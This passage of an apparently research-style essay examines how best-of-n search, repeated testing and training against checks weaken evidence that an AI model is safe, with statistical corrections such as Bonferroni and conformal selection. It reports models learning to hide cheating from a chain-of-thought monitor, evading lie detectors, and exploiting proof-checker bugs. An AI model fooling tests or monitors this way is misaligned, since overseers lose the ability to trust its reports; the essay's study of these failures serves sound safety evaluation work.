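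Best-of-n can't exploit this loophole, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the winning score grows no faster than a power of log n, and concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. But this bound applies only to the score, and the winner's quality can still fall back to the average, as in Gui and colleagues' analysis.

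Kwa and colleagues mention a partial fix for training: squeezing the scores into a limited range. This doesn't help best-of-n, because only the order of the scores matters there, so the same candidate still wins.

### When the error depends on quality

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They show how much depends on it with a small example. Quality is normal with a spread of 1. For candidates within one spread of the average, the check makes normal errors with a spread of 2. For all others, it makes no errors. The check is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors have light tails, yet a long search finds nothing outstanding. A score of 8 or more requires either a true quality of 8, with a chance of about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion, or a fairly ordinary candidate with a large error, with a chance of about 1 in 27,000. (The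 paper puts the limit of expected quality at the average, 0. It is really 1, the top of the range where errors occur, but the gain still stops there.)

Gui and colleagues prove a more general result: if errors are normally distributed but their spread varies with quality, the winner's quality approaches the level with the widest errors as n grows. If the check is least reliable on bad outputs, a long enough search does worse than picking at random. Wachi and colleagues' toy model, with errors five times as wide on unsafe outputs, works the same way.

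For answers that are simply right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the trouble starts. Suppose that right answers score higher on average by a margin d, but wrong answers' scores have a wider spread, by an amount w. With few candidates the margin decides, and accuracy improves. With many, the spread decides, and accuracy falls toward zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

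n = exp(d²/(2w²))

With a margin of 1 and a difference in spread of 0.5, the formula gives about 7 candidates. Doubling the margin raises this to about 3,000. Because small errors in estimating d and w change the result so much, the formula is better for explaining a decline than for choosing a safe n in advance.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A *reward model* is an AI model trained to predict how highly people would rate an output, and it is a common check in best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The evidence from random strings of text was less clear, but still consistent with light tails. When they searched directly for inputs with extreme scores, the highest-scoring ones they found scored only modestly higher than ordinary text, and the chat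 model would almost never have written them.

These were small models, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Earlier experiments had also found that quality declined under heavy optimisation of reward models, which Kwa and colleagues' theorem rules out if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Their preferred explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) also finds that a normal curve fits the top 20% of another reward model's scores well, even where the rest of the distribution is irregular. But a good fit in the top 20% is weak evidence about the top 1 in 1,000. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but for most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often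 varied more. So unequal errors seem a more realistic danger than heavy tails.

Tail measurements are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for four language models' outputs. The standard tail index, which is zero for a light tail and positive for a heavy one, was between 0.9 and 1.2, indicating a very heavy tail. This was an artefact of scores clustering near their maximum of 1. After a transformation that removed the maximum, the index was zero or slightly negative. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to change the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

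The tail of the scores may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt and chooses more cautiously when it is heavy, meaning that many outputs score near the top of the 0-to-1 range. This method is easy to apply because it needs no information about true quality. However, Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of the scores' tail was worse than guessing at predicting where a smaller n would help. Given one case where a smaller n helped and one where it didn't, the measure picked the right one only 36% of the time. The audited quality of the top-scoring eighth of outputs picked the right one 98% of the time, and the check's ordinary accuracy at ranking outputs did so 97% of the time. Gui and colleagues did not test the *Best-of-Tails* method itself.

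In the same data, Gui and colleagues looked at 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. In six pairs, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of the outputs was less often correct than the average output. With only 32 answers per prompt, the data can't rule out problems at even higher scores in the other 59 pairs.

### Which kinds of Goodhart's law apply

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. A search that only samples outputs and chooses among them can cause two of the four by itself.

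*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score, and this happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the link between score and quality changes at extreme scores. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Searching harder makes such cases more likely, and tests on ordinary candidates don't reveal them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model is accurate and calibrated on average, and the analysts use separate data for fitting and testing. The treatment that the model ranks highest still lies where data are sparse, and none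 of its predicted benefit is real. Independent heavy-tailed error is formally a kind of regressional Goodhart, but in practice it resembles extremal Goodhart, because the scores look trustworthy until the search reaches the tail.

*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention, such as a teacher changing the grades. An independent search involves no such intervention, because the candidates exist before the check scores them and choosing one does not change it. A misleading correlation still does harm, but as a regressional or extremal effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selection then yields longer answers that are no better. An adaptive search can also cause causal Goodhart. If a reviewer praises well-documented code and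 the assistant responds by adding comments, the comments raise the score without fixing the security holes.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, such as a model that writes some outputs to fool the check. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. If such outputs always get the top score, the risk reaches its ceiling of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, although choosing by score does not create them.

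## Theory: when a passed safety test still counts after many failures

A developer can avoid the inflation that ranking causes by keeping the first candidate that passes. Suppose 19 AI models fail a safety test and the 20th passes. It may look as if the developer kept trying until an unsafe model passed by mistake.

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that a safety test passed after many failures can mean as much as one passed on the first attempt. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training AI models with imperfect tests, summarises his example. A developer has a long list of ideas for training a model. One idea in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend, and the rest produce misaligned models. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to fool, because a very small change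 to a failing misaligned model would make it pass.

The developer could try ideas at random, discard every model that fails, and keep the first one that passes. Suppose that out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. Half of the passing models are aligned, so a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%.

Alternatively, the developer could train against the test, penalising a model whenever it fails. Training would then tend to make the small change that fools the test. Misaligned models that would have failed would now pass, so a pass would no longer be evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment would stay at about 10%. This figure is less certain than the 50%, which follows from Bayes' rule, because it depends on what the penalty does to a model.

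### Why earlier failures don't matter if the rates are known

In the example, 82% of models fail. The chance that k models fail and the next one is aligned and passes is 0.82ᵏ × 0.09. The chance that k models fail and the next one is misaligned and passes is the same, so the passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned whether it came first or twentieth.

However, the developer's total risk grows with the number of attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives a formula for language model answers that also applies here. The chance of ending up with a good candidate is the share of passing candidates that are good, times the chance that anything passes. For n attempts in MacDermott's example, that is 50% × (1 − 0.82ⁿ), and the chance of ending up with a misaligned model is the same. Both are 9% for one attempt and 43% for ten. A developer who would otherwise have released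 nothing therefore takes on more risk by trying again, even though each pass is as strong evidence of safety as before.

The argument also assumes that the test's error rates are accurate for the models being tested. Iyengar looked at wrong programs written by 17 language models for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The share that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, so a false acceptance rate measured on one model's output can be badly wrong for another's.

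### What failures reveal when the rates are unknown

In practice, nobody knows that one idea in ten works. The ideas may come from the same few researchers and rely on similar data, so they could easily succeed or fail together. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 19% of the ideas work and that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, and a pass on the first attempt still gives a 50% chance of alignment. But repeated failures are more likely if few ideas work. If the first pass comes after 10 failures, the chance of alignment is 25%, and after 20 failures it is 12%.

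Earlier failures can also raise confidence in a later pass if the uncertainty is about the test. Suppose we know that 10% of ideas work, but the test's false acceptance rate is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 65% chance of being aligned. If the pass comes after 10 failures, the chance is 74%, because the failures suggest that the test is strict. Auditing some of the failed models with a trusted measure would help show whether the test is strict or the list of ideas is bad.

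Experiments with code show the pessimistic version of this effect. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs for HumanEval until one passed the original tests, then checked it with a larger set of hidden tests. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong. This surprised them at first, because each draw is independent of the last. It happens because the models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, and the tasks that remain are harder ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined in detail. The best limit was much higher for some other models and ratios of harm to benefit.

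A model's success rate can vary greatly between tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, answers a set of 128 mathematics problems correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that, at every number of samples, automatic grading accepted more solutions than human graders did, and that false positives were more common on harder problems.

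### Retesting, ranking and learning from failures

MacDermott's result requires a new candidate for each test. If the developer instead retests one model until it passes, and the result varies at random each time, a misaligned model has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, while an aligned model is almost certain to pass. Someone who hears only that the model passed within ten tries should put the chance of alignment at about 15%, and with unlimited retests that figure falls back to 10%. The full record would still be informative, because nine failures and one pass are strong evidence of misalignment.

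Ranking replaces the 50% with a number that the developer probably doesn't know, because it depends on how common misaligned models are among the very top scores. Ranking can therefore do better or worse than stopping at the first pass.

In Iyengar's data, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weak checks was sometimes more accurate than using an AI judge and sometimes less. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it gave 86 to 93% accuracy, against about 81% for picking among answers that an AI judge accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it gave about 43%, against 46 to 49% with a single judge call. The methods differ in their checks as well as their selection rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

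Real developers also learn from failures, which makes the search adaptive. If they drop ideas that turn out to be bad, a larger share of their models will be aligned and the test will stay as informative. But adjusting a failed model until it passes is in effect training against the test by hand. Suppose such adjustments raise a misaligned model's chance of passing from 10% to 50%. A pass then gives only a 17% chance of alignment, unless the adjustments also produce more aligned models. The share of aligned models would have to rise from 10% to 36% for a pass to give a 50% chance of alignment again.

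### If aligned models are very rare

MacDermott's numbers may be too optimistic. If 1% of ideas produce aligned models, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. MacDermott accepts this, and describes his argument as a reply to people who think that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop or train against the detector.

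One possible remedy is to combine several tests. If their errors are independent and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass each test, each pass doubles the odds of alignment, and seven passes raise them from 1:99 to 128:99, a 56% chance. If aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned models 45% of the time, the developer would have to train about 118 models on average to find one that passes all seven. Producing that many candidates is easy for short programs but probably unaffordable for the largest AI models.

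It is also hard to find tests whose errors are independent. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Shared blind spots limit what additional tests can achieve. If 1% of misaligned models can pass any test the developer could devise, and 1% of all models are aligned, no number of tests can raise the chance that a passing model is aligned above about 50%.

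### When training on the test is better

The odds that a model is aligned after it passes a test are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate. Training on the test usually lowers this ratio, but it may raise the prior odds. Suppose that training on MacDermott's test makes every model pass but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A pass is then no longer evidence of alignment, but the developer has a 60% chance of an aligned model instead of 50%, and needs one training run instead of between five and six.

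This could happen if training on the test shapes a model's behaviour before the model can fool the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should probably train on some tests, and notes that they already do when they train models to produce answers that human or AI judges like. It recommends reserving other tests for evaluation, preferably ones that make different mistakes.

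The experiments it reviews had mixed results. OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while penalising signs of cheating in its chain of thought (the "CoT" of the title), the reasoning a model writes before answering. The model learned to cheat without revealing it there. A commenter, Josh Levy, objected that the monitor could not see the model's actions, so hiding the reasoning was easier than solving the task honestly. In another study, *Avoiding AI Deception*, the research organisation FAR used a lie detector to help label training data. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Strong penalties for moving away from an honest starting model had a similar effect.

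These results suggest that a good enough test can improve a model's behaviour rather than just hide the problem. But the FAR researchers knew which answers were lies, so they could tell honesty from evasion. A developer without that information would need a separate test not used in training.

### Do the right priors make corrections unnecessary?

Statisticians have long argued about a similar problem, called multiple comparisons, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses and some pass by luck. A frequentist asks how often a procedure would go wrong if people used it repeatedly. If every idea on the developer's list produces a misaligned model, the chance that at least one passes is 65% for 10 models and 99.5% for 50. A frequentist therefore demands stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, using corrections that the next section describes.

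Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that the problem can disappear in a Bayesian multilevel model. Such a model estimates all the effects together and shrinks the estimates toward their average, much as Smith and Winkler do.

They tested this by simulating exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects varied much less than the measurement errors. They compared every pair of schools in each of 1,000 simulations. The uncorrected classical method found at least one statistically significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences were in the right direction. The model used only the eight schools' results to estimate how much the true effects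 were likely to vary.

Cook clarifies in *Multiple comparisons* that the solution comes from the multilevel structure rather than from Bayesian statistics as such, and the same is true of MacDermott's example. Someone who assumes a base rate of 10% will be overconfident after 20 failures if the true rate might be 1%, whereas someone who treats the rate as unknown and estimates it from every result will lower their confidence by the right amount. This requires knowing about the failures, so a developer who reports only the pass prevents this correction too.

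The Bayesian claim also depends on the model being right. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) explicitly assumes that both the prior and the model of the data are correct. Gelman and colleagues allow that a classical correction may be reasonable in some cases, such as a published finding that attractive parents have more daughters, which was one of about 20 comparisons that the data allowed. Real differences in sex ratios are usually below one percentage point, so almost any large difference in such data is luck. Gelman joked in a 2014 blog post, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, that he now spends "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons". By then he had co-written a paper on how the problem can arise even when researchers choose their hypothesis in advance and do not search the data for results.

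For AI safety tests, the Bayesian calculation is more useful because it estimates how likely the chosen model is to be aligned. But nobody has a well-founded prior for the share of training ideas that work, and a few dozen attempts would not be enough to determine it. The frequentist calculation is a useful warning because it needs no such prior. It shows that with 50 attempts, this test would almost certainly pass at least one model even if none of the ideas worked.

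### Machine-checked proofs

If a test almost never accepts a wrong candidate, even an enormous search barely lowers confidence in the candidate it accepts. The best example is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Suppose one attempt in a million is a correct proof, and the kernel accepts one wrong proof in a trillion. Then only about one accepted proof in a million is wrong, however many attempts failed first.

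In August 2026, the AI developer Anthropic described a proof that followed many failures. An employee asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function related to the prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After some encouragement, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It did not settle the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where they all would if the hypothesis were true, up from 41.6%. The Lean version of the proof passed the standard checking tool, and mathematicians also studied the argument. The 650 failures are no reason to doubt the result, because they did not make the checker more likely to accept a wrong proof.

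The search can be far larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof after 88 hours, using roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of text). Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. OpenAI had also set its agents to work on the other open Millennium Prize problems and shifted them to this one when it looked most promising. Selecting a problem this way would seriously weaken a borderline statistical result, but it doesn't weaken a checked proof.

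The main remaining risk is proving the wrong theorem. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D, and OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. That resolves the official problem, but someone interested in fluids with no outside force would need a different theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof matches its formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant.

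AI systems can often make errors when they write the formal statement to be proved. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) tested an AI prover called Aristotle on 823 textbook problems. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the problem.

Search can make this much worse, because a misstated theorem is often easier to prove. Suppose an AI system writes a new formal statement for each attempt, and 1% of its statements are wrong. If it can prove half of the wrong statements but only one in 1,000 of the right ones, 83% of its verified proofs will be of the wrong theorem. The kernel has checked every proof correctly, but its false acceptance rate is 50% when used to check whether the system has solved the intended problem.

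The remedy is to settle the exact statement to be proved before the search starts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, takes most of its formal statements from an existing public library. An AI pipeline wrote the others, and a mathematician reviewed each one. A tool called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves the identical statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The same precaution matters for software, because a program can provably meet a specification that leaves out a security requirement.

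The kernel can also have bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, that Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published in July 2026. The disproof exploited a flaw in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the bug. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the flaw could be exploited even against Comparator. A second, independently written checker offers some protection, but Lean also reports a different bogus proof that both its own kernel and an independent one accepted.

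An honest mistake in a proof would almost never trigger such a bug. The risk is greater if an AI system searches for anything the checker will accept, especially if it can learn from each rejection.

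## Theory: corrections for multiple comparisons

Most checks accept wrong outputs far more often than a proof checker does. Suppose a team has 20 candidates, all unsafe, and a check that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe outputs. If the check's errors on different candidates are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Statisticians have several corrections for this problem, which differ in the kind of error they limit.

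The corrections all start from a *p-value*, which here means the chance that an unsafe candidate would do at least as well on the test as the candidate being evaluated. A team that accepts every candidate with a p-value of 5% or less has a false acceptance rate of at most 5%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and an allowed error of 5%, the team accepts only candidates with a p-value of at most 5%/20, or 0.25%. This limits the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of accepting even one unsafe candidate, to 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. The limit holds even if the check tends to make the same mistake on several candidates.

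*Holm's method* limits the same error but is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose 12 of the 20 candidates are unsafe. At most eight safe ones can come before the first unsafe one, so the method compares that candidate's p-value with at most 5%/12. The chance that any of the 12 has a p-value that small is at most 5%, so the limit still holds.

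The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of unsafe candidates among those accepted. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 5% × k/20, and accepts the k candidates with the smallest p-values. The standard form requires the test results to be independent or positively related.

Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.10%, 0.26%, 0.60% and 0.90%, and the rest are above 5%. Bonferroni accepts one candidate, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

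A low false discovery rate suits a team that will use all the accepted outputs and can tolerate a few bad ones. It is much less reassuring if the team will pick one of them by another score. Suppose 100 programs pass, five of them are unsafe, and those five are the fastest. A team that ships the fastest program will then ship an unsafe one. Limiting the family-wise error rate to 5% makes this unlikely, because it gives at least a 95% chance that no unsafe program passes.

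None of these methods gives the probability that an accepted candidate is unsafe, because calculating it requires a base rate, as in MacDermott's example.

### One more bit of evidence for each bit of search

Evidence, like selection, can be measured in bits. If an unsafe candidate would score at least this well on a safety test with probability p, the result provides log₂(1/p) bits of evidence against the candidate being unsafe. For the best of n candidates, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 5%/n, which is log₂ 20 + log₂ n bits of evidence. That is 4.3 bits for a single candidate and 14.3 bits for the best of 1,024. Each doubling of n adds one bit of selection and therefore requires one more bit of evidence.

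The Bonferroni correction holds even if every candidate is unsafe, so a team that knows the base rate of unsafe candidates can be less strict. If 1% of candidates are unsafe, a search over 1,024 includes about ten unsafe ones on average. A false acceptance rate of 1 in 200 then keeps the chance of any unsafe candidate passing at about 5%. Bonferroni would require a rate of 1 in 20,480, which is about 100 times stricter, a difference of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

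The extra evidence is easier to get when a candidate can be tested repeatedly, as a prompt, program or model can. A candidate with failure rate r gets through m independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − r)ᵐ, or roughly e⁻ʳᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives r = 3.0/m, the same limit as for a base rate when m inspections find nothing unsafe. For the best of 1,024 candidates, the Bonferroni correction lowers the probability to 5%/1,024, which gives r = 9.9/m. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3% for a single candidate, or below 1% for the best of 1,024. The numerator grows by only 0.69 each time the number of candidates doubles. All the candidates can take the same tests, because the correction doesn't require their results to be independent.

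A single output, such as one answer to a medical question, often can't be retested in this way, because the same AI judge would mostly repeat its mistakes. The check's false acceptance rate then has to fall in proportion to the number of candidates, to 1 in 20,480 for 1,024 candidates. Showing that a check is this accurate would require it to reject every one of about 61,000 outputs known to be unsafe. Requiring an output to pass four independent checks that each wrongly accept 5% of unsafe outputs would also be enough, but AI judges' errors are far from independent.

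| Candidates (n) | Bits of selection | Bits of evidence required | Upper limit on the failure rate after m tests without a failure | False acceptance rate required if each output is judged once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.3 | 3.0/m | 1 in 20 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 6.0/m | 1 in 400 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 14.3 | 9.9/m | 1 in 20,480 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 24.3 | 16.9/m | 1 in 21 million |

A team can avoid the correction by choosing the winner on one set of test items and testing it once on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for both approaches when choosing how strict a check of mathematical answers should be. If half the items go to each stage and the winner has no failures in the final test, the limit is 3.0/(m/2), or 6.0/m. That equals the Bonferroni limit for 20 candidates, so splitting gives a tighter limit when there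 are more than 20. However, the team chooses the winner using only half the data. If the winner fails the final test, trying the runner-up on the same items is a second comparison and needs a correction.

### Certifying prompts and settings

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns these ideas into a general procedure for AI systems. The developer lists the settings to consider, such as thresholds or prompts, and chooses the highest acceptable failure rate. For each setting, the procedure uses labelled test data to calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were above that limit. It then applies a correction such as Bonferroni's and returns every setting that passes.

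Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 10% and there are 100 test items. If only one setting is tested, it passes with up to four failures. If 20 are tested, each passes with at most two failures, and if 1,024 are tested, each passes only with no failures.

With 95% confidence, all the returned settings are acceptable, so the developer can choose any of them, even by reusing the same data. The guarantee holds only if the test items are drawn independently from the same distribution as future use and the list of candidate settings doesn't depend on those items.

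No correction is needed if the developer can order the settings in advance from most to least cautious, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that fails. To accept any bad setting, the developer must first accept the earliest bad one, which happens at most 5% of the time. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that one unlucky early failure ends the search and rules out all the later settings. This method suits thresholds, which have a natural order, better than 1,024 prompts that an AI system wrote independently.

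*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applied Learn then Test to guardrails, which are AI models that screen requests and block attacks. An optimiser wrote 20 prompts for the guardrail. The researchers kept the prompts that passed a Bonferroni-corrected test for an acceptable rate of missed attacks, then chose the one that let through the most harmless requests. They tried two models, two sets of attacks and three limits on the rate of missed attacks (10%, 20% and 30%). At least one prompt qualified in eight of the 12 combinations, and in all eight the chosen prompt stayed within the limit on new test data.

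These limits are too loose for serious harms. With 20 prompts and the 10% chance of error that the researchers allowed, certifying a missed-attack rate below 0.1% would require a prompt that caught all of about 5,300 attacks.

A larger search can still be useful despite the stricter correction it requires. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) used Holm's method to test up to 50 settings for speeding up a language model, on about 1,000 prompts. Testing more settings added valid ones faster than the correction removed them, even though many of the 50 were near-duplicates.

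### Choosing which outputs to trust

Learn then Test certifies a setting, whereas *conformal selection* decides which individual outputs to accept. This needs its own method because an average over all candidates can hide a very high error rate among the few that a search selects. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with an example from drug discovery, in which 3% of the molecules were active against an HIV target. A standard method's predictions were consistent with the truth for 90% of all molecules, but about 80% of the molecules it singled out as active were inactive. Even when its predictions were consistent with the truth for 99% of molecules, more than 35% of those it singled out were inactive.

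The remedy is to compare each new output with a calibration set of outputs whose quality is already known:

p-value = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration outputs)

Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs, and four bad ones score at least as high as the new output. The new output's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Unlike an ordinary p-value, which would compare the output only with bad ones, this one includes the good outputs in the denominator, so it is lower when bad outputs are rare. The method then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 500 new outputs and a false discovery rate of 5%, it accepts an output with a p-value of 0.5% if at least 50 outputs have p-values of 0.5% or less.

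*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses this method to decide which AI-written radiology reports and answers to questions can be used without a human expert's review. The method works with any model and any score, but the new outputs must be *exchangeable* with the calibration outputs, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

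Best-of-n can easily break the calibration guarantee. If the calibration outputs are single drafts and the new output is the best of 1,024, they come from different distributions. The calibration outputs need to be winners of the same kind of search. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* therefore applies its guarantee to the whole system, including how it generates candidates and makes the final choice, and requires all of it to stay fixed.

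Testing the complete system also removes the need to correct for n, because each test already includes the effect of the search. Suppose a team runs a best-of-1,024 search for each of 1,000 requests, and a trusted measure finds nothing unsafe in the 1,000 winners. The team can be 95% confident that the system gives unsafe outputs for less than 0.3% of such requests (3.0/m, with m = 1,000). This rate is an average over requests, so the risk for an unusual request could be much higher.

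### Estimating how good the winner is

A team may want to know how good the winner is, not just whether it passed. The team can estimate this with Smith and Winkler's shrinkage if it knows how quality varies among candidates. Confidence intervals for winners don't require that information.

If scores have normal errors with a known standard deviation, an ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the score. This is far too narrow for a candidate chosen because it scored highest. If ten candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the chosen candidate's interval contains its true value only 78% of the time, and with 50 candidates only 28%. Andrews and colleagues found the same pattern and showed that the problem shrinks as one candidate becomes clearly better than the others.

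The simplest remedy is again the Bonferroni correction, which widens every candidate's interval so that all of them are likely to contain their true values at once. The team then uses the winner's interval, which extends 3.0 spreads to each side for 20 candidates and 4.1 for 1,024.

Andrews and colleagues' *conditional* method instead accounts for the fact that the winner had to outscore the runner-up. It estimates the winner's true value as the one for which half of all scores above the runner-up's would exceed the observed score. Suppose the errors have a spread of 1 and the winner scored 3.0. The estimate is about 3.0 if the runner-up scored 0, but it falls to 1.9 if the runner-up scored 2.5 and to −3.8 if the runner-up scored 2.9. The estimates are therefore erratic when the top two scores are close, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the intervals can become infinitely long. Andrews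 and colleagues' *hybrid* method prevents this by combining the conditional method with intervals that hold for all candidates at once.

The *zoom correction*, which Zrnic and Fithian (2024) propose in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, corrects mainly for the candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. Clear losers add little to the correction, so the interval approaches the uncorrected one when the winner is far ahead. The method works even if the candidates' errors are related in unknown ways, but it needs a limit on how likely large errors are. The conditional and hybrid methods assume approximately normal errors and need an estimate of how those errors are related.

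In its simplest form, the zoom correction lowers the bottom of the interval exactly as far as Bonferroni does, unless some candidate is more than four Bonferroni half-widths behind the winner. For 1,024 candidates, that gap is about 16 times the spread of the error. Outputs that an AI judge has scored once will rarely be so far apart. For prompts tested on thousands of items, the spread might be half a point, so prompts more than about eight points behind would start to drop out of the correction.

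The zoom and hybrid intervals are right 95% of the time on average across all the candidates that might have won. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) explains that they may be right less than 95% of the time in the cases where a particular candidate wins, and that conditional methods provide the stronger guarantee of 95% accuracy in those cases.

### Adaptive search and leaked information

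The corrections so far assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data. In an adaptive search they do, so it is not enough to count only the candidates that the search actually produced.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) solves this by counting the candidates the search could have produced. If the search receives k bits of feedback in total, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of feedback. Each leads to one final candidate, provided any random choices in the search are independent of the test data. So the final candidate is one of at most 2ᵏ that were fixed before anyone looked at the test data, and the Bonferroni argument applies to all of them.

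For a candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its accuracy on m test items exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2mε²). Multiplying by 2ᵏ and setting the result equal to an allowed error of β gives:

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2m))

With 1,000 test items and β = 5%, the test overstates the accuracy of a candidate chosen without feedback by at most 3.9 percentage points. After 10 bits of feedback the limit is 7.0 points, and after 1,000 bits it is 59 points, which is almost useless. Ten bits of feedback give the same limit as an independent search over 1,024 candidates.

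Detailed scores leak more information than pass-or-fail results. A score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, which is about 10 bits, so reporting 100 scores can leak about 1,000 bits. Reporting only pass or fail 10 times can leak at most 10 bits. These limits assume that information leaks only through the reported results, so they don't apply if the AI system can read the test items.

### Giving less feedback

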